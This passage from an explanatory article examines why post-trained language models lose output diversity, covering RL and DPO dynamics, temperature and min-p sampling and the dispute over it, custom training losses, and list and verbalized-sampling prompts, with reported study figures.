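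The exact solution also assumes that a model can represent any set of probabilities, which no real network can. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, under this limit, a small β favours models close to giving a single answer. For example, suppose the reference model spreads its stories evenly over 100 plots, and training can reach only two alternatives. The varied model keeps all the plots and writes an acceptable story 95% of the time, while the single-plot model succeeds 99% of the time. Choosing one plot out of 100 gives a KL divergence of about 4.6, the natural log of 100. At a β of 0.1, the resulting penalty is 0.46, far more than the 0.04 gained in average reward, so the varied model scores higher. At a β of 0.001, the penalty is less than 0.005, so the single-plot model scores higher. A model with all 100 plots and no failures would score higher than both,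 but training cannot reach it.

Experiments give this theory mixed support. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The equal-reward formula does not explain this well, since under it the two numbers should keep their original ratio. It cannot explain the runs that settled on 2. Something in the training process must have narrowed the output beyond the ideal solution.

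The researchers also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model on real user requests, using scores from a reward model, and counted how many functionally different answers it gave to creative questions. The average was 4.01 before training, and 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard reinforcement learning methods, differences well within the margin of error. Embedding diversity fell somewhat more, from 0.220 to about 0.193. These declines are far smaller than the collapse that the formula allows, perhaps because training stopped long before the optimum.

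The paper's own method adds just enough reward to good answers with low probability under the reference model to make all good answers equally likely in the ideal solution. In the number test, many training runs with this method produced models that wrote 1 and 2 about equally often. On the creative questions, the method's better version averaged 4.62 different answers, but its embedding diversity was no higher than that of the standard methods.

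### Answers that training never samples

Reinforcement learning can only score answers that the model writes during training. Suppose a plot has a probability of 1% and each training step draws 16 stories for a prompt. The plot will be missing from 85% of these groups. When it is missing, no reward can directly raise its probability, and any increase in the probability of other plots leaves less for it. Developers usually estimate the KL penalty from the same samples, so it does little to protect a plot that is missing from them.

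*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies this process in a controlled setting with three correct answers that earn equal rewards. It uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with others from the same group. More probable correct answers appear more often and receive more total reinforcement, which makes them more probable still. Eventually two of the three become so rare that they receive almost no training signal and cannot recover. The total probability of a correct answer stays high throughout, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the loss of diversity.

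The runs that settled on a single number look like the same process. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes reasoning models that similarly converge on a few solutions and, as training continues, become less likely to solve a problem within many attempts. A rare answer that disappears early by chance may never return during training, even if it is as good as the one that replaced it. No single power or temperature would then restore the old probabilities, because chance has altered their ratios.

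But "cannot recover" here means that more of the same training will not bring the answer back. In a large model, the weights that produce a poisoned-well plot also help produce other stories about wells, poison and villages. Training on those stories can preserve the model's ability to write the plot even if the plot itself never appears.

### Unintended effects of DPO

DPO usually works from a fixed set of answer pairs, so it does not depend on the model happening to write a particular plot. For each pair, training widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, but this gap can grow even while both probabilities fall. If the preferred answer drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.1%, the DPO loss goes down, yet the 14.9 percentage points that the two answers lost have gone to answers that no rater compared.

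*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that preference training can make the preferred response less likely, even in very simple cases. The researchers trained small models on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell, on average, from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and much of that probability moved to "Yes". The effect also appeared with realistic data. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals over harmful answers cut its refusal rate on one safety test from 74.4% to 33.4%.

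The problem is worst when the model represents the preferred and rejected answers in similar ways, because lowering the probability of the rejected answer then lowers that of the preferred one too. Removing such pairs from the training data largely prevented the fall in refusals. Two stories written for the same prompt may well be this similar, although Razin and colleagues did not test stories. They also point out that the shift is harmless when the probability moves to equally good answers.

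The removed probability often goes to whatever was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and traces it to the softmax function. When a training step lowers one token's probability, every other token's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. In the earlier choice between Elias at 84%, Mara at 11% and Tom at 4%, one large step against Tom, applied directly to the logits, changes the probabilities to about 93%, 6% and 1%. Mara's probability almost halves, even though the step was only against Tom. The squeeze is stronger when the rejected answer was already unlikely.

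According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer, the rejected answer and unrelated alternatives together, while raising the probability of answers that were already likely. A plot can therefore become rare even if no rater disliked it. The size of the drop depends on which other answers raters rejected and the order in which training used them, so one general adjustment to the final probabilities would not exactly reverse it, though a different prompt might still bring the plot back.

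## Raising the temperature and min-p sampling

Temperature is a setting in the software that picks each token, so changing it alters neither the prompt nor the model's weights. If preference optimization mainly sharpened a model's probabilities, raising the temperature should flatten them and restore some of the missing variety. Any readable variety that returned this way would have been suppressed, not lost, since nobody would have supplied the ideas.

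The software divides every logit by the temperature *T* before it applies softmax:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token *i*, and *p*(*i*) is its ordinary probability, at a temperature of 1. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more, and higher ones flatten the probabilities, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to sum to 1.

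Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2 these become 0.61, 0.13, 0.11, 0.09 and 0.06, so the combined share of the four less likely tokens rises from 10% to 39%. If all five would continue the story well, this is a real gain in variety.

A real vocabulary also contains tens of thousands of tokens that would make no sense at that point. If 10,000 of them share a total probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 1, one of them turns up about once in 1,000 tokens. At a temperature of 2, their combined probability rises to two-thirds because each one gains so much relative to the top token, and the text becomes incoherent within a few words.

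### Why flattening tokens does not flatten stories

Raising the temperature can produce nonsense, and it also does not exactly reverse typicality bias. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, typicality bias raises the probabilities of whole answers to a power, while temperature works on one token at a time.

Suppose a model starts 60% of its stories with opening A, which has ten equally likely endings, and 40% with opening B, which has only one. Each A story has a probability of 0.06, and the single B story has a probability of 0.4. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the A stories a combined 18% and the B story 82%. Opening B gains because all its probability is concentrated in one story.

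Taking the square root of each complete story's probability would restore the 60/40 split. But the software picks the opening using only the openings' probabilities, and a temperature of 2 changes those from 18% and 82% to 32% and 68%. Temperature has no effect on the endings of A, which are already equally likely. A higher temperature can bring the openings closer to 50/50 but can never make A the more likely one.

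To flatten whole stories, the software would have to give each opening *a* a weight of

$$p(a)^{1/T} \times \sum_e p(e \mid a)^{1/T}$$

where *e* runs over all the endings that could follow. Ordinary temperature uses only the part before the multiplication sign. At a temperature of 2, the sum is 1 for opening B and about 3.2 for opening A. If every opening had equally varied continuations, the sums would cancel and ordinary temperature would give the right answer. Otherwise it shortchanges the openings that lead to the most stories. Computing the sum exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation at every token, which is out of the question for a real story.

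### How much temperature a gap needs

For two tokens whose logits differ by Δ, the odds between them at temperature *T* are $e^{\Delta/T}$. The temperature that produces any chosen odds is therefore

$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\ln(\text{odds})}$$

In the earlier choice of a lighthouse keeper's name, Elias had a logit of 3 and Mara 1. A 60/40 split would need a temperature of about 5. If the gap between the logits were instead 14 nats (natural-log units), one token would be about 1.2 million times as likely as the other, and a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

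That temperature also makes nonsense tokens much more likely. A nonsense token whose logit is 20 below the top one would have about 30% of the top token's probability. With 100,000 such tokens, one of the two sensible choices would come up about once in 20,000 draws, so high temperatures are useful only if something removes the nonsense tokens.

### The min-p rule

Sampling software often combines temperature with a rule that discards unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the likeliest ones. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a cutoff that moves with the probability of the top token. Their rule, min-p, keeps a token only if

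$$p(i) \ge m \times \max_j p(j)$$

and then rescales the probabilities of the tokens that remain. They recommend a value of *m* between 0.05 and 0.1. This is what happens to the five tokens when *m* is 0.05 and the software applies temperature first:

| Ordinary probability | Temperature 1, with min-p | Temperature 2, with min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0.11 |
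| 0.02 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.06 |

At a temperature of 1, the cutoff is 0.045 and only the top token passes, so min-p on its own makes this step less varied. At a temperature of 2, the cutoff is 0.03 and all five pass, while the 10,000 nonsense tokens are still far below it.

Min-p sampling is meant to allow variety only where the model has several plausible continuations. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, the model completes a sentence that describes a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. Raising the temperature to 3 lowers the probability of "light" from 98.3% to 34.4%. Min-p then discards every token except "light" and "sunlight", which brings "light" back up to 80.9%. In a fantasy scene where a battle has just begun, many more tokens pass the cutoff, and the probability of the most likely one falls from 70.3% to 18.5%.

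The effect of raising the temperature depends on whether the software applies it before or after the cutoff. If the cutoff comes first, only the 0.90 token survives in the example above, and no temperature can restore the others. If temperature comes first, raising it also lowers the cutoff. A token then survives if its ordinary probability (at a temperature of 1) is at least $m^T$ times that of the top token. With *m* at 0.05, that threshold is 1/20 of the top token's ordinary probability when the temperature is 1, 1/400 when it is 2 and 1/8,000 when it is 3.

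When the gap is 14, it doesn't help to apply either the cutoff or the temperature first. If the cutoff comes first, it removes the rarer token. If temperature comes first, each of the 100,000 nonsense tokens has about 30% of the top token's probability, well above the recommended cutoffs.

### The dispute over min-p

The original evidence for min-p in creative writing came from an AI judge and a survey. GPT-4 Turbo compared a small open chat model's answers under different sampling settings with its answers under ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, so a score of 50% means no difference. Min-p did best with *m* at 0.1 and a temperature of 1.5, where it won 56.5% of comparisons, give or take 3.7 points. With a different random seed, the same settings won 52.9%, which is within the margin of error of 50%. Top-p with *p* at 0.9 won only 2% at the same temperature. Min-p evidently keeps text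 readable at high temperatures, but that text was at best slightly better than ordinary text, and win rates don't measure variety.

For the survey, Llama 3 70B answered the prompt "Write me a creative story?" under various settings. The 54 participants who passed the attention checks rated three samples from each setting for quality and for how different the three felt, on scales from 1 to 10. These are the average scores, quality first, for the settings meant to give high diversity:

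| Temperature | Ordinary sampling | Top-p, 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.96 / 7.66 | 7.67 / 7.04 | 8.02 / 7.74 |
| 2 | 7.85 / 7.57 | 7.75 / 7.66 | 7.98 / 7.96 |
| 3 | 6.83 / 7.43 | 7.11 / 7.49 | 7.57 / 7.66 |

The paper originally left out the column for ordinary sampling and stated that min-p consistently beat top-p. In June 2025, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch reported in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* that they had found the missing scores, a third of all those collected, in data the min-p team had posted online. They compared min-p with ordinary sampling and with top-p at each temperature, testing quality and diversity separately. Min-p won five of these 12 comparisons by the usual standard of significance. After correcting for the number of tests, it won only one, for quality against ordinary sampling at a temperature of 3.

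The original analysis pooled every setting into a single test, including a top-p setting of 0.1, which leaves almost no choice of tokens and got diversity scores of about 2. Schaeffer and colleagues also read the participants' written comments and counted more people who preferred ordinary sampling than who preferred min-p.

Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the comparison was unfair, because the min-p team had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p in the judged test, and had reported the higher of two scores for min-p but the lower of two for top-p. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave every method the same amount of tuning on school mathematics problems, the methods performed about equally well for most models. The min-p paper had also claimed that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, but that number came from a text search with many false matches.

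The min-p team replied mainly by revising the paper. They restored the missing column, withdrew the repository count and ran a second survey. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, says they changed the paper after peer review had ended, in some cases without announcing it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the first survey's weak result to their software, which had applied the cutoff before the temperature and so made the methods behave more alike. For the second survey, they reversed the order, used complete stories and told participants to penalize incoherence.

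This time, at a temperature of 3, min-p with *m* at 0.1 scored 5.80 for quality, against 1.23 for top-p and 1.03 for ordinary sampling. The order of operations can't fully explain the change between the surveys. Ordinary sampling discards no tokens, so it has no order to reverse, yet its quality score at this temperature fell from almost 7 to about 1. The longer stories, the stricter instructions or some other change in the software must account for that drop.

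The second survey's min-p scores follow the loosening of the cutoff closely:

| Temperature | *m* | Effective cutoff ($m^T$) | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1/10 | 7.57 | 6.97 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1/20 | 7.33 | 6.63 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1/100 | 7.50 | 7.10 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1/400 | 6.03 | 7.80 (disputed) |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1/1,000 | 5.80 | 5.90 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1/8,000 | 1.27 | 1.30 |

Schaeffer and colleagues calculate from the posted data that the disputed score should be 5.80. They accept that min-p can help at high temperatures but point out that all the methods do worse at those temperatures than at a temperature of 1, so a writer who wants the best stories has little reason to use them.

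The critics are right about the claim of consistent superiority, but both surveys have a more basic weakness as evidence about lost range. The first based its diversity scores on a single set of three samples per setting. The second showed participants only one story per setting, so its diversity scores can't measure how much a model's stories differ from one another. Neither survey included a base model. In the first survey's high-diversity settings, tripling the temperature changed each method's diversity score by less than half a point. With a stricter min-p cutoff of 0.2, the same increase raised the score from 5.83 to 7.60, but ordinary sampling scored 7.66 at a temperature of 1.

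### Good tokens among bad ones

Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined the model's probabilities directly to find out why sampling rules recover so little diversity. They call a continuation valid if it could lead to an acceptable answer, and they distinguish two ways a model's probabilities can fall short.

A model has good order calibration if it ranks every valid token above every invalid one. A cutoff in the right place would then keep all the valid tokens and remove all the invalid ones. Shape calibration is more demanding because it requires each token's probability to be proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it. In the example of the two openings, a model with perfect shape calibration would choose A ten times out of eleven, because ten of the eleven stories start with A.

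That standard treats all valid answers as equally desirable, and a base model that wrote exactly like its training text would fail it too, so poor calibration does not show that post-training removed anything.

To measure order calibration in stories, the researchers stopped a model partway through a text, forced it to continue with a chosen token, and let it finish, always taking its most likely next token. Another model scored the finished story for grammar, sense and overall quality. A token counted as valid if all three scores were at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with human labels 81% of the time. The researchers repeated the test for tokens far down the model's ranking.

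In one case, a Qwen model had begun a story with the word "In". The top-ranked next token, "2045", led to a story about the last library. The token ranked 201st led to a story set in Obsidian City, and the one ranked 507th turned the opening into "Inebriated". Both of those stories scored 10. The 508th, a Chinese word, led to a story that scored 5. The 23,606th, "gone", made the opening ungrammatical, but the 35,007th, "Darth", led to a good story about a droid in Darth Vader's castle. Any cutoff low enough to include "Darth" also includes many tokens that, like "gone", make the opening ungrammatical.

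The same pattern appeared across the study's 14 models, which came from several families and varied in size. Larger models ranked tokens slightly better, but when the researchers required 80% of the tokens above the cutoff to be valid, the cutoff still excluded most of the valid continuations at every size.

They then tested how much variety a better filter would allow. For the first two tokens of this continuation, an "oracle" filter limited the choice to tokens already labelled valid, and the model wrote the rest normally. For the ordinary methods, they tried many temperatures and cutoffs and reported the most diverse result in which at least 80% of outputs were valid.

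| Method | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| Temperature alone | 0.25 |

Compared with temperature alone, min-p added 0.04, top-k added 0.08, and the oracle added 0.15 by intervening in just two tokens. The spread across prompts was 0.11 to 0.15 around each average, so the ranking of the ordinary methods is uncertain. The oracle also drew evenly from the valid tokens instead of following the model's own probabilities, and some of its gain probably comes from this flattening rather than from better sorting of good tokens from bad.

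The losses should grow with length, according to a theorem by Banayeeanzade and colleagues about texts with many positions where good and bad tokens mix. If most finished texts have to be valid, the sampler can use only a few loose cutoffs, since each one risks a bad token. Everywhere else it has to cut strictly, and each strict cut removes a fixed share of the valid continuations. If that share were 20%, only about 1% of the valid texts would still be reachable after 20 such positions. The theorem covers every rule that keeps the top of the ranking and drops the rest, even one that picks a new cutoff at each token.

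However, the theorem is about the number of texts, and most valid texts are rewordings of others. A plot with thousands of possible wordings can lose 99% of them and still be available. The measurements supporting the theorem's assumption also cover only three consecutive tokens, so nobody has shown how fast plots disappear over a whole story.

A second theorem covers temperature when the ranking is perfect and probability falls by a constant factor from each token to the next. Temperature must then stay low enough to keep invalid tokens rare, which leaves the probabilities of the valid ones uneven. As the required validity approaches 100%, the best achievable diversity, measured as a share of the maximum, falls by at least half at every position with a real choice.

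Adjusting the sampling settings worked completely in one simple case. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random US state and gave the sampler the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which ones they were. With a high enough temperature, this produced valid answers spread evenly over all the states. The model had ranked the valid tokens first, and ordinary cutoffs had failed only because they could not locate the boundary between valid and invalid tokens. When the task was to produce random digits whose sum stayed under a limit, even knowing the number of valid tokens was not enough, because valid and invalid tokens were mixed in the ranking.

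The missing states are therefore a clear, or nearly clear, example of suppressed range, since the sampler needed only a count. The case for stories is much weaker. Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that the valid alternatives are present in the model's distribution, but so is every token in the vocabulary. When a token ranks 35,007th, the model has contributed almost nothing to its selection. Forcing "Darth" on the model is like adding a random noun to the prompt, and the good story that follows shows mainly that the model can develop an idea it is given.

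Even after a rare first token, the model soon returns to familiar details. Two of the researchers' examples began with tokens ranked 10,002nd and 42,273rd. One is about the last human tending a glowing fern and the other about a magic paintbrush, but the main character in both is called Elara, a name common in the lighthouse stories. Part of this repetition comes from always choosing the most likely token after the forced one, but it suggests that a rare opening alone won't restore a wide range of stories.

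On this evidence, adjusting temperature and cutoffs restores a modest amount of variety in stories, but sampling does not recover the rest. A different prompt still could, since a good opening ranked among thousands of bad ones under "Write a story" might be near the top under another request.

### Changing the loss instead

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of temperature in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* and propose solving the problem in training. They compare a model's texts with a reference collection, such as stories written by people. Precision is the share of the model's texts that would fit in the collection, and recall is the share of the collection that the model's texts cover. Recall doesn't reward nonsense, because random noise is diverse but covers none of the collection.

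Their analysis uses a simplified model with two flaws. At one position in the text it gives some acceptable tokens too little probability, and at another it gives a little probability to unacceptable ones. Raising the temperature corrects the first flaw but makes the second worse. As the temperature increases, recall rises and then falls, usually to below its level at a temperature of 1. The fall is steeper when acceptable tokens are a small part of the vocabulary, as they are in real text. The researchers estimate that fewer than 4% of tokens cover 90% of the probability at a typical point in a story.

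Experiments roughly agreed. When a model learned to write arithmetic problems from unbalanced examples, recall rose with temperature and then collapsed. For stories, recall barely rose before falling.

Standard training lowers the loss −log *q* on each token of an example text, where *q* is the probability that the model gives that token. One of the new losses multiplies the standard loss by $q^{1-\alpha}$, with α set above 1. At an α of 1.4, a token with a probability of 1% counts 6.3 times as much as under the standard loss, and one with a probability of 50% counts 1.3 times as much. The model therefore learns more from the parts of human stories that it would have been unlikely to write.

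Verine and colleagues trained small models on WritingPrompts stories with this loss and with a second loss, λ-PR, which uses a more complex weighting. The figures are percentages at a temperature of 1.

| Model and loss | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, standard | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| OLMo 1B, α = 1.4 | 54.2 | 11.9 |
| OLMo 1B, λ-PR | 81.3 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, standard | 77.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, λ-PR | 59.9 | 19.0 |

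On the smaller model, λ-PR widened coverage by about 40% without reducing precision. On the larger model, it more than doubled coverage, but many more stories fell outside the range of human writing. The researchers recommend training for coverage first and then lowering the temperature, which can recover some precision. They also found the new losses less stable than the standard one.

Both models' recall improved as they trained on thousands of human stories, and neither had lost range to preference optimization beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that a different loss can produce a model with a wider range, but not whether an existing chat model still has its base model's range.

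## Asking for several answers, with and without probabilities

Sampling settings change how the software picks from a model's probabilities, while a new prompt changes the probabilities themselves and so might bring out a plot that no sampling setting can reach. The simplest such prompt is a list prompt, which asks for several answers in one reply, as in "Write five short stories" instead of "Write a short story". This prompt mentions no plots, so any plot in the reply comes from the model.

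### How a list gets past the usual answer

A model writes the items of a list one after another, and each finished item becomes part of the text that the model continues. The probability of a list of *k* stories is therefore

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_k \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

where *x* is the request and $y_i$ is story number *i*. The first story has nothing before it and is often the typical one. When the model begins the second, a lighthouse keeper is already on the page. Lists rarely repeat an item, and post-training has taught the model to do what a request asks, so another lighthouse keeper is now an unlikely continuation and other plots gain the probability. Five separate requests have no such effect, because every reply starts from the same text.

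The earlier example of three equally good stories shows how much difference this can make. After optimization, the lighthouse keeper had a probability of 0.966, the forged will 0.032 and the train robbery 0.002. Suppose the model keeps the same relative odds in a list but never repeats a plot. If the lighthouse keeper comes first, the forged will comes second about 94% of the time, and the remaining plot comes third. A single list of three therefore contains every plot, even though the relative odds haven't changed. A real model has far more than three plots and may repeat itself, but a plot's place in a list still depends much more on its rank than on how far its probability is below the favourite's.

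*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capable model can list different ideas without random sampling. Even if the software always picks the most likely token, the items can differ because each one changes the text that the next one follows. The paper treats variety as part of following instructions, an ability that can improve with post-training even while token probabilities become more concentrated.

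After a certain number of items, however, the later ones in a list become weak or start to overlap. Asking for many separate lists does not fully solve this, because each list starts from the same prompt, so differences between lists again depend on random sampling.

A user can also ask for one story and then for "another one" in the same conversation. The earlier stories stay in the model's context, as they do in a list, and each new story gets a whole reply. But this takes one call to the model per story, and the first request doesn't indicate that more will follow. The wording of the later requests may also matter, since "another joke about coffee" doesn't specify that the joke should differ from earlier ones.

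In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of getting several answers from a model. They wrote 100 prompts, ranging from "Tell me a riddle" to a request for the name of a Fields Medal winner, and eight of the researchers answered each one. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then gave eight answers per prompt under each method. Repeating the prompt produced little variety. Paraphrasing it each time helped only slightly, as did a standing instruction to give every user a novel answer. When the researchers kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight people. GPT-4o and Gemini also beat the human answers on the benchmark's combined measure of novelty and quality.

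It makes sense that instructing a model to be novel had only a weak effect. A new conversation contains no earlier answers to avoid, and a model can respond to requests for originality with a typical answer too.

The match with human writers is less impressive than it looks because the models were explicitly told not to repeat themselves, while the eight people worked separately and two of them named the same Fields Medal winner, Maryam Mirzakhani. The result shows that a model can find eight different answers, but not that its answers are distributed like those of eight people. *NoveltyBench* similarly describes the diversity as "not inherently built into the models' output distributions" and says that users have to elicit it.

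### What verbalized sampling adds

A different team, led by another Zhang, proposed verbalized sampling, in which the model gives a probability with each item in the list. The standard prompt tells the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and to give the text and probability of each. Another version asks for responses from the tails of the distribution, each with a probability below 0.10. The user can lower that threshold to ask for more unusual answers. The researchers sent the prompt six times to get 30 stories.

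They justify the method with an argument about what a collapsed model does with different kinds of request. Suppose post-training has narrowed a model so far that it always gives the same reply to the same prompt. If the prompt asks for one joke, the reply is always the base model's most likely joke. If it asks for five jokes, the reply is always the same list, and someone who picks from the list at random gets each joke a fifth of the time. If it asks for jokes with probabilities, the reply is a fixed set of pairs $(y_i, p_i)$. Someone who picks according to the stated numbers gets each joke with probability

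$$P(y_i) = p_i$$

If every $p_i$ equals the base model's probability for that joke, this procedure reproduces the base model's distribution exactly. If each $p_i$ is off by at most ε, so is each resulting probability. A plain list can't reproduce the distribution because it doesn't show which items should be common.

The algebra is correct, but it proves only that such a reply is possible. The proof assumes rather than shows that a tuned model writes accurate probabilities. The exact version also needs a reply that contains every answer the base model might give, which is practical for the 50 US states but not for stories. A completely collapsed model would return the same five stories each time, and changing their probabilities would not produce any others.

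The stated probabilities of stories can't be literal either. Even if a model gave every token of a 200-token story a probability of 90%, the whole story would have a probability below one in a billion. A threshold of 0.10 therefore rules out no stories. The model probably treats the threshold as a request for something unusual. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues tried seven ways of defining the number, including a percentage, a confidence score and perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is), and found none that was clearly better overall.

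In the creative-writing experiments, the researchers kept all five answers from each reply and counted them equally, ignoring the probabilities. By their own argument, this makes verbalized sampling equivalent to a list prompt. If it still produces more variety than a plain list, the request for probabilities must have changed which stories the model wrote.

### The creative-writing results

Zhang and colleagues gave models 100 prompts for each of three tasks: continuing a poem from a given opening, continuing a story from a given opening, and writing a joke on a given topic. Each method produced 30 answers per prompt. Nine models wrote the poems and stories, and ten wrote the jokes. They included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers used embeddings to measure semantic diversity as a percentage, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate quality out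 of 100.

These are the averages over the models, with diversity first and quality second:

| Task | Single requests | "Another one" | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 / 61.9 | 14.9 / 63.0 | 18.3 / 61.2 | 21.9 / 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.3 / 59.7 | 26.0 / 60.3 | 29.6 / 56.9 | 34.7 / 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 / 84.0 | 57.6 / 84.2 | 57.5 / 83.9 | 62.5 / 82.8 |

Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of single requests. Asking for a list without probabilities achieved 66% of that gain for poems, 59% for stories and 85% for jokes, so most of the improvement comes from asking for several answers at once. Repeated requests produced as much diversity as lists for jokes and less for poems and stories, though the quality was slightly higher.

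One model, asked five times for a joke about cars, replied each time that the car got a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road. With verbalized sampling, it gave five different jokes, including one about a sheep that drives a Lamb-orghini. Three stories that began "Without a goodbye," written with ordinary prompting, were all about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. The stories written with verbalized sampling had three different plots, none of them supplied by the prompt: a friend's farewell email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

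People also rated pairs of answers for how different they were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Both answers in a pair came from the same model and method.

| Task | Single requests | List | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, both the human ratings and the embedding scores showed that a plain list produces nearly all of the gain in diversity. For stories, where the raters judged plot, the list was hardly better than single requests, and almost the whole improvement came with the probabilities. This is the best evidence that verbalized sampling does something a list does not, but it rests on only 30 pairs per method and one model for each task. By the embedding measure, a plain list raised the diversity of stories from DeepSeek-R1, the model used for that task, from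 24.8 to 41.8. Either the embeddings measured something other than plot, or 30 pairs were too few to show the difference.

Zhang and colleagues report that diversity gains are 1.5 to 2 times as large for larger models as for smaller ones. They compared GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' individual scores support this finding for poems but not for the other tasks. Story diversity rose by 10.4 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 10.2 for GPT-4.1, and by 12.4 for Gemini Flash and 11.2 for Gemini Pro. The smaller models also gained slightly more on jokes.

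Stronger models seem to lose less quality when the method makes their stories more varied. Quality scores fell from 50.1 to 43.4 for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 43.8 to 37.8 for Llama, but stayed about the same for Gemini Pro and OpenAI's o3. The average drop of three points therefore understates the loss for someone using a small model.

Quality recovered when the prompt also told the model to think step by step before answering. Average poem diversity reached 25.8 and quality 64.7, both better than with ordinary verbalized sampling. The study includes no plain-list condition with the same thinking step, so the thinking step may explain the improvement.

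Lowering the threshold in steps from 1 to 0.001 generally increased diversity on all three writing tasks with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash. Users can therefore roughly control variety without changing the sampling software. However, the plain-list prompts in the comparison didn't ask for unusual answers, so a phrase such as "include some surprising ones" might have the same effect. On factual questions with a limited set of answers, GPT-4.1 covered the most correct answers at a threshold of about 0.1 and slightly fewer at 0.01. Below 0.01, the models often returned nothing.

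### Fifty states

To test the claim that verbalized sampling brings back the distribution a model learned in pretraining, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 to name a US state. In the verbalized version, the models listed all possible answers with a probability for each, and the researchers averaged the probabilities over ten trials. For comparison, they counted how often each state's name occurs in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million web documents.

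The table gives the KL divergence between each result and the web counts, where zero would be a perfect match.

| Method | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 16.16 | 14.89 |
| List | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Verbalized sampling | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Single requests did badly because they kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. The lists named every state equally often, so both models got the same score. Only the verbalized probabilities reproduced the unevenness of the web counts, with high values for the states people write about most.

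A score of 0.12 is impressive, but it is indirect evidence because no base model was tested. The web counts measure how often people mention each state, which could differ considerably from how often a base model would name it when asked to "Name a US state". RedPajama is also only a stand-in for the training data of Claude and GPT-4.1, which their developers have not published.

The other side of the comparison consists of numbers that the model wrote down, not states that it chose. A tuned model could produce good numbers from general knowledge. It has learned that California has far more people than Wyoming and appears in far more news stories, and it can base its estimates on that. Someone who had never sampled from a language model could write a fairly good table the same way. The result shows that the tuned model retains information about how often words appear in text, which is weaker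 than showing that it retains the base model's tendency to produce them.

The same researchers also ran a test that counts the answers models actually gave. It used 40 questions, each with at least 20 correct answers, and collected 100 responses per question in batches of 20. Averaged over eight models, the KL divergence from web counts was 14.43 for single requests, 4.27 for lists and 3.50 for verbalized sampling. The models gave 10%, 64% and 67% of the correct answers at least once, respectively. The questions were different, so 3.50 is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.12. Asking for lists instead of single answers made a very large difference, and adding probabilities made a small further one.

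For the states, the list is the more useful result. Both models produced all 50 names on request, though their ordinary answers mostly repeated a few. The names were easy to recover because they form a short, well-known set that many documents list in full, whereas no such list exists of the possible plots for a story about a bear.

### Comparisons from 2026

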